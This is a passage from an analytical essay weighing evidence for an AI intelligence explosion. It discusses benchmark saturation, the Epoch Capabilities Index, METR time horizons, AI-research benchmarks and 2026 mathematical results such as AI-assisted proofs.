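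In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that benchmark designers pick tasks that current models fail but that look achievable with current techniques, and that companies then work on exactly those tasks. His examples are FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two very hard sets of questions on which leading models started at around 0–5% and newer models soon passed 20%. Lambert was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which automated research sets off an intelligence explosion.

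Contamination is a different problem. The bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, and models learn from public text, so a model may have seen the solution before the test. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that contamination and badly designed tests had made the benchmark a poor measure of the best models, as Baker (2026) recounts in *Passing tests are not enough*. Bad tests can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular fix, so a test may reject a different fix that works as well.

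A company can avoid contamination and still train for the test. According to Lambert, AI companies don't train on the test questions themselves, but they very commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks almost identical. He concludes that abilities in the areas people measure are "continuing" rather than accelerating.

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark's is legitimate, and the model may well learn the skill, just as a student who practises on old exam papers usually learns some mathematics. But it makes the benchmark score weaker evidence of the model's other abilities. Rising scores on a well-known benchmark may only show that companies can improve what they choose to work on. If scores also rose on a test that no company had prepared for, that would suggest models were getting better in general.

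### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

If every benchmark lasts only a few years, a long record of progress has to combine many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. The formula is:

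score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. In that case, a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score.

For example, suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the easy one's difficulty is set to 0. Model X scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 4. Model Y is tested only on the easy benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 1. Model Z is tested only on the hard one and scores 27%, so its capability is 3. Z therefore ranks two units above Y, even though its score is lower and the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

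Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single number per model predicted most scores fairly well. The exceptions suggest some specialisation. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted at programming and worse on a benchmark involving images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A system that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at everything else might therefore start an intelligence explosion without a remarkable ECI.

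Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. (Anthropic calculates its own version of the index.) Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, in Epoch AI's data from September 2026. The best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. The best score among models without this ability had risen by 6 points a year. Fable 5's score is uncertain by about three points either way, which is nearly three months of progress at the recent rate.

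Saturation adds to the uncertainty because large differences in capability produce almost the same score near the top of a benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example from a simplified model of the index, in which one score determines a future AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

The most serious objection to the ECI is that its scale has no natural unit. The choice of 130 and 150 is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the formula also determines which gains count as equal. A rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88% because of the curve that Ho and colleagues chose, not because anyone has measured the two steps.

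The consequences are easy to see if we replace C with a new quantity K = e^C and replace D with Q = e^D. The formula becomes:

score = K^α / (K^α + Q^α)

This version predicts the same scores, so we couldn't use benchmark results to determine which is right. But when C rises in a straight line, K grows exponentially. We could also measure capability as 1 / (200 − ECI), which ranks the models in the same order. If the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year, this measure would reach infinity in early 2029, although nothing special would happen to AI then.

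Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line on an ECI chart and an exponential curve on a time-horizon chart can therefore describe the same progress, so neither shape is enough to show whether progress is steady or explosive.

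A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than the general shape of the curve does. If capability starts rising twice as fast on a certain date, its rate of increase will double on that date under any smooth change of scale. The faster rise since the first reasoning models is therefore hard to attribute to the formula. It could still come from the tests, if researchers added many benchmarks that suit reasoning models at about the time those models appeared. Ho and colleagues say their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

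They also tested their method on simulated data with realistic amounts of noise, where it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely after a doubling as after no change. If the probability of a doubling was 20% beforehand, an alarm would raise it to about 40%, which is enough to justify investigating but not much more.

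Their estimate of algorithmic efficiency is even less certain. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, they measured how capability rose with compute within three families of models, each trained with a single method. Their central estimate was a sixfold gain a year, but the range ran from a factor of 1, meaning no improvement, to a factor of 50.

### Scores and useful work

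Even a perfect scale of benchmark performance wouldn't show how much useful work a model can do. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and 47 written by humans, without knowing which were which. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, or "merges". The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the reviewers approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are.

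After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the bug. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' verdicts than on the benchmark.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their changes after a review. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

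For the pace of progress, the size of the gap between automatic and maintainer scores matters less than whether it is growing. If maintainers always accepted half of what passed the tests, the benchmark would exaggerate how useful models are but still give the right growth rate. METR found that maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic ones, but considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that had set records on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Yes-or-no verdicts can also hide progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes maintainers would accept hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

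*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later steps between writing code and releasing a finished product. It followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and collaborating on code. It compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The table shows the estimated output of a programmer who had adopted all three, relative to using no AI tools.

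| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, if two inputs start out equally important, an unlimited supply of one raises output by only 26%.

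New apps became more common in three of four large online marketplaces, with little change in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, explain such gaps in general terms in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and adoption across the economy, which each happen at their own speed. A model can improve in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first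 had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, however quickly benchmark scores rise.

This is a strong argument against predicting economic change from benchmark scores. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion, because that could begin inside a single company. A laboratory that builds a better AI researcher can use it the same day, without waiting for customers, regulators or app stores. A commenter on the Interconnects article defends this possibility with figures from *AI 2027*, though he calls them more aggressive than his own expectations. In that scenario, a company uses a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 40 times human speed, and research goes about 25 times faster.

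The reply addresses slow adoption, but not slow steps inside the laboratory. A company's researchers also have to check code, run experiments and decide which results to trust, and Demirer and colleagues' figures suggest how much of a gain can be lost over such a series of steps. The size of the loss in AI research is uncertain, because their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. Public benchmarks would not settle the matter quickly either, because if a company kept its best models to itself, even a huge improvement would appear in Epoch AI's data only after a release.

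## Does success at specialised tasks support the claim?

Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, and for most of that time success at one task didn't carry over to others. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its programmers had worked out with strong players, and it couldn't play any other game. In 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In 2020 the same company's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them, but neither system can do the other's task.

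In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. Deep Blue won without general intelligence, so superhuman skill at chess turned out to be almost no evidence about a program's other abilities.

DeepMind's next Go program, AlphaGo Zero (2017), came closer to the pattern Good had described. It learned entirely from games against itself, so every improvement also gave it a stronger opponent to learn from. After three days it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. But getting better at Go did not make it better at designing learning algorithms, so it never improved the method that trained it.

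### One model in many fields

Unlike these programs, a single leading model of 2026 can write software, prove theorems and propose experiments. Deep Blue's victory came from work that applied only to chess. A general model that solves a hard problem may be using abilities that other work also needs, such as following a long argument, noticing a mistake and trying another approach. Ho and colleagues found that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores, which suggests that models' abilities overlap a good deal.

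Mathematics is a good test of how much this matters. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how far general models advanced in six months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had for the first time settled a somewhat famous problem, a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize.

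On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical results, in 722 manuscripts divided into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute search. The rest needed a general argument. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost $100 to $1,000.

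On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how often prime numbers occur. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the work towards a promising analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Few people expected a proof so soon. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that any of the remaining Millennium Problems, which included the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

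VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes these results as crossing a threshold. It does not yet call them a singularity, because people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Problems. He objects to people who call a feat the real test, then name another once AI achieves it.

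Aaronson's complaint is fair, since a test chosen in advance provides stronger evidence than one chosen afterwards. Yudkowsky makes a related point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. After the earlier successes, one could still suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This was harder to believe of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had so often named it beforehand as a warning sign.

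But people had chosen chess in advance too, and it was a bad test because a machine could pass it without broad ability. Williams leaves open whether mathematics is another bad test. The proof may mean that AI is close to superintelligence, or the skills behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. In that case, models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

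The mathematical results are better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory was, because models of the same kind also program well. The results are much weaker evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't in itself produce a better model, and steady progress would also have reached hard theorems eventually.

### Why tasks with cheap checking come first

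Models improved early at mathematics and programming partly because computers can check the answers. In one common training method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Developers can give a model more of this practice when marking is less expensive and more reliable.

Checking also helps when people use the finished model. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, and a checking program can pick it out. Without such a program, somebody has to read 500 plausible answers, of which about 495 are wrong.

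Alpöge's proof, an extreme example, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Nobody could have refereed it by reading, but independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several checking programs. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of OpenAI's October results.

There is no definite test for a wedding plan or for most science, where researchers judge one another's work without a single score. Success at checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about other tasks. Yudkowsky replies that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making AI better at making AI.

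He is right about part of AI research. A programmer can measure in minutes whether a change makes a small program faster. But a company may have to spend millions of dollars on a training run to learn whether a new design works at full scale, and no test can establish in advance that a research direction deserves a year's work. The disagreement is largely about how much of AI research can be tested quickly, and how far progress on that part can go without progress on the rest.

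Cunningham and colleagues put this into their economic model by splitting AI capability in two. Narrow capability is whatever helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability is whatever produces value in the wider economy. With training compute and human labour held constant, algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if:

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on narrow capability × effect of narrow capability on research) > 1

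Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is how much existing efficiency helps or hinders the search for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the pace of new improvements by 0.4% and raises narrow capability by 0.8%. If each 1% gain in narrow capability raises the pace by another 1%, the pace rises by 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2% in total. Because this is more than the 1% gain in efficiency, efficiency's annual percentage growth keeps rising.

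Models could set off an acceleration in AI research without being broadly capable, so failure at a task like planning weddings is poor evidence against one. The specialised tasks that matter most are the ones that make up AI research, so a proof in number theory is only indirect evidence for an acceleration. Even if AI research accelerated, broad capability could lag behind, for instance if companies ran short of data for teaching practical skills.

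### Testing models on AI research

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. All the problems came with a scoring program, none needed months of work, and the models tested are now two years old.

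The pattern suggests that agents found the easy improvements quickly and then got stuck. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, written later by METR researchers, compares improvements to apples on a tree, where agents pick the low ones easily but can't reach the high ones. As an example of a low apple, it cites an AI system called TTT-Discover, which made a piece of code used in AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the task found its strategy similar to the best human ones, "but executed better". As an example of a high apple, it cites Muon, a training method based on a deeper idea, which people invented during a public contest, where it cut training time by 21%.

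In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR analysed the contest's history in April 2026. Over 22 months, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR sorted the records by how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderately deep ideas together accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper ones for the remaining factor of about 1.5. So an AI system that found only shallow improvements could still be very useful.

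Four of the records listed an AI system as co-contributor, and none involved a deep idea. One system found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. But four cases are too few to show that AI ideas are shallower than recent human ones. The records also omit failed attempts, the compute each system used and the amount of human guidance. The contest's model is tiny, so some of the tricks may not work on a model a thousand times larger.

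In July 2026 METR used the same contest to compare what agents and human researchers achieve for the same money. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which both would achieve equal improvements. The agent would achieve more than the researchers below that budget and less above it. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend on chips and model use, and had them try to improve on a record set in March.

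GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-ups that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The human work behind the whole contest was worth about $250,000 by the same method. These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. The horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The measure also leaves out people and agents working together, who may do better than either alone.

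A larger experiment the next month shows how much the starting point and the model matter. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs of 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access and started well behind the human record. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Catching up with known progress is easier than extending it, and the models may have learned many of the ingredients from published research. But neither point explains why Fable 5 did twice as well as Opus 4.8 from the same starting point. Prime Intellect found that the better models had much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully.

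These contests test a researcher's ability to choose good experiments together with the ability to carry them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments separately. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours of work on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts took part, with at least two attempting each task under the same conditions. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

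This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate its own development, the estimated probability that better experimental taste alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their data also give good reason for caution, because the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

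Both trends come from the same runs. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 10%. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 90% is half as efficient as the expert, while one that reaches 100% in that time is equally efficient. An 11% better result therefore doubles the efficiency score. Both measures are valid, but anyone who forecasts an explosion from one of them has to explain why it is the right one to use.

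Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions to look for original ideas, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the result may reflect how little anyone can invent in 40 hours more than a weakness of the models. A stronger limitation is that real research rarely comes with a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' efficiency. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the second figure is unfair to the model, and four tasks are too few to be sure that the drop is real.

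TasteVal also doesn't measure the ability to choose a problem worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer, by testing whether a model can judge which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing because the benchmark has only 92 pairs of proposals.

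### Has the pace of discovery changed?

If AI had become a major source of discoveries, the public record should show more discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked this in one of METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates. They collected histories of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in their pace around January 2026.

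Software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, showed a sharp acceleration:

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in all of 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | June 24 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | August 5 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | August 11 |

The people who found new security flaws credited AI for many of those in cURL and OpenSSL, but for only 1.3% of Microsoft's. The number of flaws that attackers had exploited grew much more slowly.

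In mathematics, the two researchers saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint site rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this count measures output better than discovery. On five well-known lists of open problems, AI had helped solve three problems in 2026.

Seven histories of optimisation showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its last four annual releases. Progress in the nanoGPT contest was too irregular to tell whether it was accelerating.

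This pattern poses a problem for anyone who expects an explosion soon, because improving algorithms is the kind of discovery that could feed back into AI. Cunningham and Rush offer four possible explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on other discoveries. Optimisation may be harder for language models. Companies may keep their best improvements secret. Or the records may be better in some fields than in others.

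Results since then have settled the question for mathematics. Between 2000 and August 2026 mathematicians solved one Millennium Problem, and in the following three months people working with AI solved two more. These results also make the first explanation look weaker. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's October results cost at most about $1,000 each. METR's agents spent up to $10,000 on the nanoGPT contest for gains of 1.5% or less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI used a newer and stronger model.

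Mathematics also offers thousands of targets. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them, which was enough to produce hundreds of theorems. Someone who needs a better way to train one particular model has a single target, and a method that fails 94% of the time may not reach it. The Riemann hypothesis was also a single target, which is why it is more impressive than the October results.

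The flat optimisation record is weaker evidence than it looks because AI companies may be keeping improvements secret. They gain prestige from publishing theorems but lose an advantage by publishing training methods. The few improvements they have announced are real but limited. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

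## How far can a trend in AI progress be extrapolated?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually start from a trend rather than a single achievement, most often the trend in METR's time horizon. The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, which is easier to picture than a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending the trend gives a date by which AI would complete projects that take a person a month or a year.

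### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a particular kind of program, takes a person three seconds. Another, rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

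The researchers then timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times, so they estimated the length.

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues described the decline for each model with a logistic curve:

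chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 should succeed on about 64% of five-hour tasks and 36% of twenty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only two hours, a typical gap, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

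METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and that models usually finish them several times faster than people do. The horizon is often mistaken for how long an AI can work by itself. At a 50% success rate, a model's chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

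Kwa and colleagues then plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. The points from 2019 to early 2025 lay close to a straight line, with a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were shorter but doubled just as fast.

### The faster trend since 2024

Kwa and colleagues suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, and results from later models confirmed it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time on METR's current fit as 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. This interval lies entirely below the original one, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update of November 20, 2026 found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

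| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figures come from three versions of the task collection. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger collection in January 2026, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

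Forecasts depend heavily on whether they use the old doubling time of seven months or the new one of 3.5 months. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year on the slower trend, to about 52 hours, and 10.8-fold on the faster one, to about 172 hours. METR counts 167 hours as a month of work, so the faster trend reaches month-long tasks in a year and the slower one in two. After two years, the faster trend gives about 1,850 hours, close to a full working year.

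### What the measurements can't settle

METR can measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them, as METR's Ajeya Cotra describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 129 days, a horizon would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement is, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

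The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), raised this ceiling by adding much longer tasks. But Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. METR had earlier compared its estimates with real attempts and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the task's true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore take 10 hours or 160. Such errors partly cancel out over many tasks, unless the estimators all tend to err in the same direction.

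The time horizon estimated for a strong AI model also depends on the choice of statistical model. In March, METR (2026) tested this by changing Opus 4.6's record to show no failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change made its performance strictly better. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail an easy task, so a few careless mistakes flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. A handful of tasks can affect the estimate as much as the formula does. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the same model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed its successes on the few long RE-Bench problems.

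These errors affect each model's horizon more than the trend. If METR's tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which moves the trend line up without making it steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at the current pace. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best experts, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

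Doublings can also differ in difficulty even when the trend on the chart is a straight line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easy range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so progress in that period may look faster than it was. This can't explain why horizons have kept doubling quickly since then, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so no chart can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially".

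An AI that could do any task a person can, however long the person would need, would have an infinite time horizon but finite abilities. A sharp upward turn in METR's chart could therefore mean that models were approaching this level rather than improving themselves explosively.

### Messy work and judgement

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the work is under way. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This gives some support for extrapolating the trend to real work, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

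The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap is far larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their employees gave to models. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of this gap may exist because METR's human times come from people who are new to the project. When METR tried tasks from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI and Google timed their tasks on experienced staff, the difference in familiarity alone would reduce the gap to a factor of between about 2 and 8. The longer horizons are also extrapolations from another index, not measurements by METR.

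Naam's evidence on growth matters more for forecasting. OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But four months is a short record, and employees probably give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down.

METR's November update tried to measure judgement directly. Models designed new AI evaluations in one test, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving, however. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Three or four grades of quality are not enough to estimate a doubling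 time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

The trend on the kind of task METR originally measured could continue for years without showing when AI will be able to choose a research direction. The trend is therefore limited evidence about an intelligence explosion, unless progress on checkable work is enough to start one.

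### Eight curves and four measures

Even on checkable tasks, forecasters have to decide which curve to extend. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight candidates. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Between them were a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and four curves that bend smoothly upwards.

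Epoch AI tested them on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line, the time horizon is growing exponentially. If the line bends upwards, growth is faster than exponential.

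A flexible curve can always pass close to the points it was fitted to, so a good fit to past data proves little. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to early data only and measured its error in predicting later models. For the ECI, the first test used scores up to June 2024. Epoch AI then added one observation at a time up to the present, refitting every curve and repeating the test each time. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

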